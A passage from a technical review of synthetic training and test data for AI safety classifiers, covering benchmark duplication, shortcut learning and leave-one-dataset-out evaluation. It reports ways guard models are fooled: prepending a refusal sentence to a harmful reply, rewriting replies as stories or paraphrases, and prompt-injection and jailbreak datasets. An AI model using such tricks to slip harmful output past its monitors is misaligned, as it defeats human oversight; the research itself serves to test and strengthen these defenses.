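Some of these terms are probably false alarms. A term was flagged only if none of the workers used it in their queries, and another worker might have used it. Three annotators checked a sample and judged that 45 percent of the flagged terms in it would require research. The figure rose to 68 percent when they included terms that a searcher might know from personal experience.

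A model that writes harmful prompts is in a similar position. GPT-4 worked from written definitions when it generated prompts for WildGuardMix, so it may have used the policy's own vocabulary, or technical names that a curious teenager wouldn't know. Ma and colleagues studied only searches, so the rate in harmful prompts could be higher or lower.

Model-written abuse can be less varied than abuse written by people. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had models with their refusals disabled rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones. The human-written toxic versions of those sentences contained 390 distinct insults, and the models' versions contained 293 to 367, depending on the model. Qwen3-32B used one expletive 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

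Pletenev and colleagues conclude that models use a small, repetitive set of insults. But their prompt asked for added profanity, which could explain some of the repetition. The pattern also varied by model. In the text from the smaller Llama 3, the top expletive made up 41 percent of the uses of the five most common terms, compared with 42 percent in the human data.

Model text can be more varied than what people type. In Liu and colleagues' study, real users scored 59 on a measure of how many words go by before a text becomes repetitive, while the prompted simulators scored between 112 and 153. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared four ChatGPT models with 240 human writers and found differences on all six of its measures. GPT-4.5 had a more varied vocabulary than older models and was one of the two models least like people. A developer who pushes a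 generator towards more variety may therefore move its text further from what users write.

Real and simulated users make different mixes of requests even on the same subject. In the conversations about job applications that Liu and colleagues studied, real users mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, such as a résumé, while GPT-4o-mini playing the user asked how to improve one. Across all domains, the total variation distance from the real mix (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of percentages) was 28 points for GPT-4o-mini and 10 for UserLM. Training UserLM on real messages thus brought its mix closer to that of real users, and a later section considers this approach for safety classifiers.

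Developers usually choose the mix of topics in harmful prompts, so a topic's share of WildGuardMix reflects Han and colleagues' list rather than how often users raise it.

Most of this evidence is in English. Liu and colleagues removed conversations in other languages, and the people in Zhou and colleagues' study were mostly English speakers in the United States. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024, and 113 were only in English. One covered 106 languages, but by machine translation from English, which would not reproduce the slang or mixed languages that people type.

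### AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench, a 2023 list of 520 harmful requests, and HarmBench, which has 400 direct requests, are among the most widely used tests of whether a model refuses. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) audited the wording of both and found that the most common words and phrases included "steal", "step-by-step instructions" and "without getting caught". Such wording makes the harmful intent of many requests obvious, and the paper found that safety results change substantially without it.

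The audit argues that even unskilled attackers rarely write so openly. That is plausible for attackers who expect a filter, but the audit contains no sample of real attacks to compare with. Users who aren't trying to get past a filter may well be blunt.

The evidence of repetition is stronger. Golchin and Wetter compared every pair of prompts within each set and counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, where 1 is the maximum, more than 45 percent of AdvBench was duplicated. At 0.85, about 11 percent of its prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94 percent of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. HarmBench had much less duplication, 16 percent at 0.85, but that was still more than the 3.5 percent in its GSM8K comparison sample.

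A test set with near-duplicate prompts has fewer distinct cases than prompts. If a classifier flags one of ten near-identical requests to hack a government database, it will probably flag the other nine, and its recall will rise as much as if it had caught ten different requests.

AdvBench's repetition probably comes from how its creators made it. A 2026 review, *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, calls the set hand-curated, but the original paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), describes using a language model to generate it. The researchers wrote 50 harmful requests, then repeatedly showed five of them to a version of the Vicuna model without safety training and asked for ten more.

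Hand-written prompts can be unrealistic too. Röttger and colleagues classed 70 of their 144 datasets as hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them, and found very few made of natural conversations with a chatbot. Like model-generated prompts, prompts that a researcher writes from a list of harms are guesses at what users would type. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. Röttger and colleagues note that one set of 200 harmful questions generated by GPT-3.5 resembles the human-written SimpleSafetyTests.

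Researchers have also trained classifiers on AdvBench. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) paired the dataset's 520 requests with an equal number of harmless prompts that ChatGPT wrote when asked for "safe and useful prompts", such as a request to explain supply and demand. The two sets differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harm, so a classifier could separate them without learning much about harm (see the next section).

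Newer collections rely less on AdvBench but are not necessarily closer to real traffic. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (October 2026) used 69,454 harmful requests from public sources. Only 504 came from AdvBench and 372 from HarmBench, but 70 percent came from WildJailbreak, whose prompts are also synthetic.

### Valid questions can still be too easy

Developers often check synthetic test items one by one, as Han and colleagues did with WildGuardTest's labels. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) show what such checks can miss. They had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests: CondaQA, on the implications of negation, and DROP, on reasoning with quantities.

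Generating the data took several rounds of prompt revision and filtering. One of the researchers then judged 73 percent of the generated CondaQA questions and 89 percent of the generated DROP questions valid under the original guidelines. Sixteen language-processing researchers also compared generated and human-written items without knowing which were which. For most types of item, they chose the generated version at least as often as the human one.

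Gill and colleagues then tested five models on both versions. They used only generated items that had passed the validity check and for which at least two of three people agreed on the answer.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
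| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

(CondaQA scores are accuracy, and DROP scores measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.)

Every model scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, by 17 to 24 points on DROP. GPT-4o ranked last on the human-written CondaQA questions but first on the generated ones, so the generated set would have misled even someone who only wanted to rank the models. The samples were small, though, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

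Llama-3.3 was a partial exception, because its accuracy on CondaQA hardly changed. But on a stricter measure, which requires the right answer for a passage and three edited versions of it, its score fell from 51 to 36 percent on the generated set.

Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated questions follow the guidelines closely but lack the creativity of the human ones. The human questions in CondaQA were also considerably longer, the reverse of the pattern in simulated conversations. These are reading comprehension tests, so the size of the effect may not carry over to moderation, but the same reasoning applies. Annotators who confirm that a prompt is harmful are checking only its label, and a correctly labeled test can still lack the difficult cases that users produce.

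### A synthetic set that guards flagged less often

Synthetic prompts can be difficult. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Google that divides a subject such as self-harm into three levels of increasingly specific topics. A model searches for published research on each topic and extracts the occupations, groups and countries concerned. Another prompt then instructs a model to combine these details into questions that a particular kind of user might ask.

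Rashid and colleagues compared these questions with two other sets about self-harm. They created the generic synthetic set by telling a model to act as a safety tester and write queries from a policy definition. For the human-written set, they cite a 2021 paper on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media forums, so that set may contain forum posts rather than chatbot messages.

They ran three unnamed guard models on the queries alone, and again on the queries paired with replies from four chatbots.

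| | Human-written | Generic synthetic | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries passed as safe, guard A | 29.6% | 35.6% | 73.0% |
| Queries passed as safe, guard B | 13.7% | 11.3% | 56.4% |
| Queries passed as safe, guard C | 40.3% | 2.0% | 47.1% |
| Pairs flagged as unsafe, guard A | 0.07% | 0.19% | 0.56% |
| Pairs flagged as unsafe, guard B | 2.08% | 4.16% | 4.21% |
| Pairs flagged as unsafe, guard C | 0.60% | 0.56% | 1.44% |

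All three guards passed more of the NodeSyn queries than of the generic synthetic or human-written ones. Guard C passed 2 percent of the generic synthetic queries but 40 percent of the human-written ones, so a developer who tested it only on generic synthetic queries would have expected it to flag nearly everything. Guard A showed no such gap, so the effect of synthetic text depends on the guard as well as the generator.

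Human reviewers checked only whether the NodeSyn queries were relevant to self-harm, not whether each one was harmful, so the high pass rates don't establish the weakness in the guards that Rashid and colleagues infer. Many of the queries are written from the viewpoint of researchers or healthcare professionals, and a guard should pass a nurse's question about warning signs. Without a harmfulness label for each query, readers can't convert the pass rates into recall or false-positive rates.

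The paper's violation rate, the share of pairs a guard flagged, is even harder to interpret. A low rate could mean that the chatbots gave few unsafe replies or that the guard missed many unsafe ones. To separate the two, Rashid and colleagues had another language model rate the same replies. It rated 16 percent of the replies to NodeSyn queries unsafe, several times the share that any guard flagged.

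Part of that difference comes from the label policy. The rating model could mark a reply as unsafe for failing to offer sources of help, while guard C's policy forbade content such as instructions for suicide and did not require a reply to mention a helpline. People reviewed 700 of the model's ratings, across both self-harm and medical advice, and found errors in about 9 percent. The model therefore applied its own rubric reasonably well, but its ratings are not a fair test of guards that apply a different one.

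Guards A and C flagged NodeSyn pairs more often than pairs from the other sets. Guard B flagged NodeSyn and generic synthetic text at practically equal rates, 0.05 percentage points apart. Rashid and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for all their comparisons of flagged responses, but a difference that small could not reach that level with a few thousand pairs.

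## Do classifiers learn the generator's habits instead of the harm?

Every method of making synthetic data leaves artifacts, which are regularities in the text that have nothing to do with harm, such as a recurring opening phrase or frequent lists. An artifact does little damage if it is equally common in harmful and harmless items. If it is much more common in one class, a classifier can learn to predict the label from it. This is called a shortcut, and it works on data from the same source but fails on other data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that once a model finds a predictive feature, its decisions may depend entirely on that feature, even if it is only an artifact.

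A classifier is most likely to learn the generator's habits when harmful and harmless items come from different sources. Ordinary chatbots refuse to write most harmful replies, so a developer might get those from a model without safety training and the harmless ones from an ordinary chatbot. The classifier can then tell the two classes apart by any habit that differs between the two models. The training set that paired AdvBench with harmless prompts from ChatGPT has this flaw.

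### An invented example

Suppose a test set has 500 harmful replies from model A and 500 harmless replies from model B. Model A uses a bulleted list in 3 percent of its replies, and model B in 98 percent. A classifier that flags every reply without a list would catch 485 of the harmful replies and wrongly flag 10 of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.97.

In the product, a single chatbot writes all the replies. It uses a list in 60 percent of harmful replies and in the same share of harmless ones.

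| Flag every reply without a list | Synthetic test | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 97% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.975 | 0.5 |

In the test, a missing list is 48.5 times as common in harmful replies as in harmless ones (0.97 / 0.02). In the product, it is equally common in both, so it is no evidence of harm, and the classifier does no better than chance.

A trained classifier would rarely rely on style alone. Suppose it judges 80 percent of replies correctly from their content and uses the list rule for the rest. On the synthetic test, its recall is 99.4 percent and its false-positive rate is 0.4 percent. In the product, recall falls to 88 percent and the false-positive rate rises to 8 percent. The classifier would still look competent, but it would wrongly flag harmless replies at twenty times the rate measured in the test.

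### Sources and labels in WildGuardMix

Han and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by generating harmful and harmless prompts in the same ways, but in the published counts, a prompt's source still partly predicts its label. The table counts a prompt once for each training item that contains it and leaves out 3,501 items that GPT-4 wrote to provide more complex replies.

| Source of the prompts | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
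|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, adversarial | 20,267 | 20,089 | 50% |
| Synthetic, direct | 22,575 | 8,948 | 72% |
| Annotators | 2,130 | 7,361 | 22% |
| Real users | 944 | 944 | 50% |

A rule that flagged every direct synthetic prompt and passed every annotator-written one would correctly classify 73 percent of the items from those two sources, compared with 60 percent for a rule that flagged them all.

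These counts show that a shortcut was available, but not that WildGuard learned it. WildGuardTest couldn't reveal whether it did, because all of its prompts are synthetic. Sources are easy to tell apart, though. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), covered in the next section, could identify a prompt's source dataset from every internal representation it tested.

### The refusal shortcut

The replies in WildGuardMix have a much stronger imbalance. Developers often use models that refuse to produce harmless replies to harmful prompts, and models that comply to produce harmful ones. In WildGuardMix, the models refused or complied as instructed. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) counted the resulting labels, along with those in GR-Train, the dataset used to train the GuardReasoner guards.

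| Replies to harmful prompts | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

WildGuardMix labels all 10,651 of its refusals harmless. A classifier that only recognised refusals and called every other reply harmful would therefore be right for 89 percent of the replies (93 percent in GR-Train). But a chatbot can say it won't help and then help anyway, and WildGuardMix has no examples of that.

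To test whether guards had learned this shortcut, Feng and colleagues took the harmful replies from two test sets, 282 from WildGuardTest and 394 from Aegis 2.0. They added a short refusal sentence to each reply and changed nothing else. The reply was still harmful, so a guard that had flagged it should have flagged it again. They tried three refusal sentences and counted a reply as flipped if at least one of them changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. They also tried three control sentences that were not refusals, to measure how often adding any sentence would change the verdict.

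They ran the test on nine guards from six families. These are the results for WildGuardTest, as percentages of all the harmful replies:

| Guard | Caught before any change | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2 | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
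| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 76.6 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard caught 67.4 percent of the unaltered replies, so a flip rate of 37.7 percent means it lost more than half of its correct flags. On the Aegis 2.0 test set, its flip rate was 55 percent. The two Nemotron guards, which trained on Aegis 2.0 or on data derived from it, were barely more sensitive to refusals than to the control sentences. For the 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, the difference was about 2 points, or six replies, which is weak evidence of a shortcut.

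WildGuard's verdicts depended on more than individual words. Adding a fragment of one refusal sentence that did not refuse anything flipped its harm verdict on no replies, adding a bare refusal flipped it on 4.6 percent, and adding the full sentence flipped it on 21.4 percent. In 38 percent of the cases where an added sentence flipped WildGuard's harm verdict, its separate refusal verdict did not change. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the figure was 81 percent. So misclassifying the whole reply as a refusal explains only some of the errors.

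The added sentence was the only change, so it caused the flips. The evidence that the training data caused the guards' sensitivity is only correlational. Guards trained on the two unbalanced datasets were among the most affected, and those trained on Aegis 2.0 were the least. But the guards also differ in size and base model, and Llama Guard 3 1B, whose training data Meta has not published, had a higher flip rate than GuardReasoner-8B.

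Feng and colleagues suggest that Aegis 2.0 helped because its developers added 5,200 synthetic safe replies with more variety, some of which explain the danger or offer other help. Retraining a guard without those replies, or retraining WildGuard with harmful replies that contain refusals, would test this explanation directly, but Feng and colleagues did neither.

They found a way to repair the guards without retraining them. They froze a guard's weights and gave each of its attention heads and feed-forward neurons (the basic components of a language model) an on/off switch. They used up to 300 cases in which a refusal had flipped the verdict, and 150 ordinary replies, to find a small set of components that produced the error and that the guard could do without. They then switched those components off permanently.

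For WildGuard, this meant switching off 8.6 percent of the components. Its flip rate fell from 37.7 to 2.9 percent, and its recall on unaltered replies rose from 67 to 72 percent. Across the seven repaired guards, the average flip rate fell from 16.4 to 3.4 percent. GuardReasoner-1B's flip rate was still 11.7 percent, and Qwen3Guard-0.6B lost 3 points of recall.

The repair is a second intervention, and it shows that the shortcut depends largely on components these guards don't need for their other judgements. It also worked on BeaverTails, a dataset that wasn't used in the search. But Feng and colleagues used the same three refusal sentences in both the search and the tests, so the repair may work less well with other wording.

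*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) proposes changing the training objective instead. Its guard learns to score how well each label explains the whole text, which should give any single phrase less influence. The guard had the best average rank on seven held-out benchmarks, though that doesn't show that it avoids shortcuts.

### Rewording a reply can change the verdict

Surface features other than refusals also affect guards. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bulleted lists, news reports and stories. People who labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99 percent of the time.

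The story versions caused the most errors. HarmBench's classifier missed 36 percent of the harmful replies told as stories, up from 12 percent. ShieldGemma missed 70 percent, up from 50, and WildGuard missed 12 percent, up from 2. Llama Guard 3 did not miss more, but it wrongly flagged 18 percent of the harmless stories, up from 12. The samples are small, and WildGuard's increase amounts to five replies.

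In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guards on paraphrased replies. Depending on the guard, 36 to 75 percent of the replies it had confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Fewer than 1 percent of the replies confidently rated safe flipped to unsafe. The same small model wrote the paraphrases and checked that their meaning had not changed, so it may have softened some of the harmful replies. Training Llama Guard 3 8B to give every paraphrase of a reply a similar score cut its average flip rate from 45 to 25 percent, and its accuracy on a human-labelled test set rose by 2 points.

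General-purpose models can have similar biases. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 models pairs of replies that differed only in whether they began with an apology, and asked which reply was safer. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the one with the apology, but Command R tended to choose the one without. These models were not trained as safety classifiers, so a guard's bias towards apologies may come partly from its base model. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant add that if 80 percent of the safe replies in a dataset contain an apology, a model's good agreement with the human labels can't show whether it recognises safety or only apologies.

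### Generators leave recognisable traces

A classifier can use a generator's style as a shortcut only if it can tell that style from others. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each reply. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

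| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original reply | 97.1% |
| The reply after another model paraphrased it | 91.4% |
| The words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| The formatting alone, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| A summary by another model | 58.1% |

Paraphrasing all the text with one model therefore leaves most of the traces in place. Some are differences in content, such as how much detail a model gives.

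Models also pick up traces from their training data. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen model on replies from Llama and another on replies from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9 percent of the time.

Newer models can often tell which lab's model wrote a text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 labs and asked who had written each one. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8 percent of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but for only 35 percent from the other eight labs. It rarely named the exact model.

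The three best detectors wrongly attributed at least 89 percent of Kimi K3's texts to Claude. Desai and colleagues think this may be because Moonshot, the Chinese lab that made Kimi K3, trained it on Claude's output. A dataset built with Kimi and Claude could therefore be less varied than its list of generators suggests.

Both studies used replies or longer texts, so a one-line prompt may be harder to trace to its generator. A classifier can use a generator's style as a shortcut only if that style correlates with the label, so the style would not help if a single generator wrote both classes in the same way.

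### Detecting synthetic training data from a classifier's behaviour

Classifiers seem to learn some of these traces. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, tried to tell from a classifier's outputs alone whether it had been trained on synthetic text. They reasoned that such a classifier would be unusually confident about other synthetic text.

Their simplest method sends the classifier n synthetic texts with known labels and averages the probability that it gives to each correct label. With C(x, y) for the probability that classifier C gives to label y for text x, the method reports synthetic training data if

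(1/n) · Σ C(xᵢ, yᵢ) > τ

To set the threshold τ, the auditor trains 10 reference classifiers on real text only and 10 with some synthetic text, then picks the value that best separates the two groups.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on classifiers for film reviews, news topics and spam. With 200 queries, it was right 86.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A second method, which needs access to the classifier's internals, was right 94.4 percent of the time.

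Querying with real text gave 93 percent accuracy when the training data was entirely synthetic. When the training data mixed real and synthetic text, accuracy with real queries fell to 68 percent, while synthetic queries still gave 87 percent. A classifier trained on a mixture can therefore look normal on real text and still respond differently to synthetic text.

Wu and colleagues deliberately built synthetic-trained classifiers that were about as accurate on real test data as their other classifiers, so their results show that synthetic training data changes a classifier's behaviour, but not how much accuracy a safety classifier would lose on real traffic. Their tasks were also easier to define than harm, and for two of the three, the generators paraphrased real texts.

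### Testing a dataset for shortcuts

Before any real traffic is available, a developer can look for shortcuts by testing whether style alone predicts the harm label. The developer removes the words that carry the content and trains a small classifier on the remaining features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. AUC is a better measure here than accuracy, because about 83 percent of the replies in WildGuardTest are harmless and a classifier that flagged nothing would be right that often. An AUC well above 0.5 means that style predicts the label. That is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a flaw, since some harmful text, such as abuse in capital letters, has a distinctive style.

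Another test for reply classifiers is to have them label the replies without the prompts. High accuracy is not suspicious in itself, because many replies are obviously harmful on their own. The test is informative for replies whose correct label depends on the prompt. For example, "Yes, that should be enough" is harmless after a question about flour for a cake, but not after one about a dose of poison. If a classifier still labels such replies correctly without the prompt, it is probably using an artifact in the replies.

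The developer can also train on text from one generator and test on text from others. Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025) used this method in *RoSE* to choose generators for sentiment, topic and intent classifiers in 11 languages. They trained a small model on each of six generators' output and averaged its scores on the output of the other five. In 20 of 33 cases, the generator with the highest average also produced the classifier that did best on human-labelled data. Always picking the largest generator was right in 12 cases. Scores across generators therefore give some indication of performance on human text, at least for these tasks.

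Testing a classifier on one new generator isn't enough, as work on detecting AI-written text shows. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested two detectors on text from models newer than their training data. One missed few texts from Gemini 3 Pro but many from GPT-5.2, and the other did the reverse.

Training on text from many generators can make a classifier less dependent on the habits of any one. In *LLMTrace* (2025), leaving a whole family of models out of the training data for an AI-text detector lowered its F1 on that family by less than 1.5 points. *LLMTrace* concludes that the detector had learned signs common to all AI text. Those signs are useful to a detector, but if most of a safety classifier's harmful examples were synthetic and most of its harmless ones came from people, it could use the same signs to separate the two classes without recognizing harm. Testing it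 on text from a different generator would not reveal this, so the developer also needs some human-written text in both classes.

The last test compares error rates by source, separately for harmful and harmless items. Overall accuracy would mix the classifier's errors with differences in how many harmful items each source has. In this invented example, the average hides the problem:

| Source of the harmless prompts | Prompts | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate |
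|---|---|---|---|
| The main generator | 750 | 7 | 1% |
| People | 250 | 53 | 21% |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

The prompts from people might be harder. To check, the developer can have one model rewrite a sample from both sources in the same style, confirm that the labels still hold, and score the rewrites. If the gap mostly disappears, style was probably the cause. Rewriting can also make a prompt clearer, so the developer should, like Feng and colleagues, include a control, such as a rewrite that keeps the original style.

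Each combination of source and label needs enough items for a reliable comparison. If a classifier wrongly flags 6 of 50 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate for that source could be from about 6 to 24 percent.

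## How far do scores fall when a whole data source is kept out of training?

The checks described so far detect particular shortcuts, such as relying on formatting or refusal phrases. A developer also needs a test that can expose shortcuts nobody has thought of. The usual test, a random split, can't do this. The developer shuffles the data, trains on perhaps 80 percent of it, and scores the classifier on the rest, so any artifact the classifier relies on is about equally common in both parts.

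In the invented example of the two models, harmless replies almost always contained a list. After a random split, the rule "no list means harmful" works just as well on the test replies as on the training replies. A larger test set would make the score more precise but would not expose the rule. Cross-validation, which divides the data into, say, five parts and tests on each in turn, would not expose it either.

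Synthetic data adds another problem because pipelines often generate many versions of the same prompt. If one version is in the training set and another is in the test set, the classifier may recognise the second without having learned anything general.

### Splitting by concept

*HaloGuard 1.0* handles these near-copies by keeping everything derived from one idea in the same part of the data. This includes the original prompt, its harmless twin (which keeps the topic and vocabulary but changes the intent), every jailbreak wrapper or encoding of either, and all the translations.

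The developers' main reason was that, if a harmful prompt were in training and its harmless twin in the test, the score would measure recognition of a shared topic rather than judgement of intent. But a classifier that had only learned to associate the topic with harm would get the twin wrong, so this kind of leak could lower the score. Leaked paraphrases and translations have the same label as the original, so they are more likely to raise it.

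Other projects group prompts in similar ways. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a filter that stops coding agents from leaking secrets, keeps together prompts that come from the same template and differ only in names or values. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of dialects in text-to-image safety systems, keeps each prompt with its five dialect versions.

This kind of grouping requires a record of how each prompt was made. For other people's datasets, a developer has to look for near-copies in the text itself. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, tested a detector for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads, such as an email. They grouped texts that shared at least about 80 percent of the distinct five-character sequences found in either (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8 or more). They used the difference in F1 between a random split and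 a grouped split to estimate how much near-copies raise scores. They acknowledge that their method misses translations and heavy paraphrases, and their headline scores still come from the random split.

Splitting the data by concept removes near-copies between the training and test sets, but both sets still contain patterns produced by the generator. *Not Safe for All* found no systematic near-copies across its split and concluded that its classifier's strong score came from real differences between safe and unsafe concepts. The split makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but the classifier could still have used a pattern common to all the prompts from the same process.

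### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A leave-one-dataset-out test removes a whole source from training. With K datasets D₁ to D_K, the developer trains K classifiers, each on every dataset but one, and scores each classifier on the dataset it has not seen:

LODOᵢ = score on Dᵢ of the classifier trained on all datasets except Dᵢ

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity applied this method, already used for other machine-learning tasks, to classifiers that detect malicious prompts. He combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47 percent of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password from a chatbot, while the harmless ones include ordinary questions and emails from the Enron corpus. Two of the password datasets shared a system prompt, so Fomin merged them,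 leaving 17 for the test.

For each test, Fomin trained a logistic regression rather than a guard model. It classified prompts as malicious or harmless using an existing language model's activations (internal numerical values) at the end of the user's message. Such a linear classifier takes minutes to train, which makes 17 rounds of training practical.

| Language model supplying the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
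|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports that scores fall by 8.0 to 16.5 points when a whole data source is kept out of training, although the rounded scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9. With Llama, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores lower than a random harmless one rose from 0.4 to 8.8 percent.

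Six of the datasets come with official test sets, and the AUC on those was 0.997. The next table, again for Llama, compares the classifier's accuracy on each official test set with its accuracy when it had no training data from that source.

| Dataset | Official test set | Whole dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (mixed attacks) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
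| Qualifire (mixed attacks) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (mixed attacks) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (mixed attacks) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Keeping the Enron emails, which are all harmless, out of training raised the classifier's false-positive rate on them from 0.8 to 17.4 percent. Nearly all the other emails in the collection carry attacks, so the classifier may have learned to treat the email format itself as a sign of an attack.

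Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can label their examples correctly just by recognising the source. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of both.

The results for plain harmful requests are the most relevant to guard models. The classifier caught 91 percent of AdvBench but only 43 percent of HarmBench when the dataset being tested was left out of training. When Fomin left both out at once, the share caught across the two fell from 71 to 45 percent. Training on one had apparently helped the classifier catch requests from the other, so a leave-one-dataset-out test is too easy when a similar dataset stays in training.

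Cross-validation also did not predict which classifier would fail on which source. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of an agent's tools, the classifier built on Llama caught 98.9 percent of the attacks and the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

Scores can fall much further when a classifier has fewer training sources. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained similar classifiers on one malicious dataset and one harmless one. The classifiers were over 98 percent accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. On other datasets, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the better of two classifiers caught 29 percent of HarmBench and 42 percent of AdvBench, and the worse one caught 8 and 15 percent. Fomin's classifiers, trained on 16 other datasets, did much better on both. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests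 that more training sources help.

Wang and colleagues also tested what their classifiers had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of test prompts while keeping the wording around it, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers using Llama's activations still flagged 75 to 91 percent of these harmless prompts. After GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, the share flagged fell to 4 percent or less, so the phrasing had caused most of the errors.

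### Features that depend on one dataset

To look for the cause of the gap, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, and Fomin checked whether that weight survived the removal of each dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the full classifier and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is missing, the feature's retention is

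rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps about the same weight whichever dataset is left out. A value near 0 means its weight depends on a single dataset, and a negative value means its weight changes sign. One feature kept only 3 percent of its weight when jayavibhav was left out.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts with Llama and 22 of 50 with Gemma. These counts depend heavily on the cutoff. With Llama, the share rises from 14 percent at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56 percent at 0.7. Retention also can't distinguish an artifact from a genuine sign of attack that occurs in only one dataset. For example, a feature that detects requests for a password might lose its weight when Mosscap is left out of training and still be a good reason to flag a prompt.

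The datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier trained on the same features identified a prompt's source correctly 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for random guessing among 18 sources.

If classifiers rely on the data source, an obvious fix is to make them ignore it. Fomin tried seven standard methods for doing this, six with Llama and one with Gemma. The table shows how each changed the overall leave-one-dataset-out result.

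| Repair | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Switch off the shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Train against a second model that tries to guess the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts in each dataset | 0.0 |
| Give small datasets more weight (inverse square root of size) | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Give small datasets more weight (inverse of size) | −1.0 |
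| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

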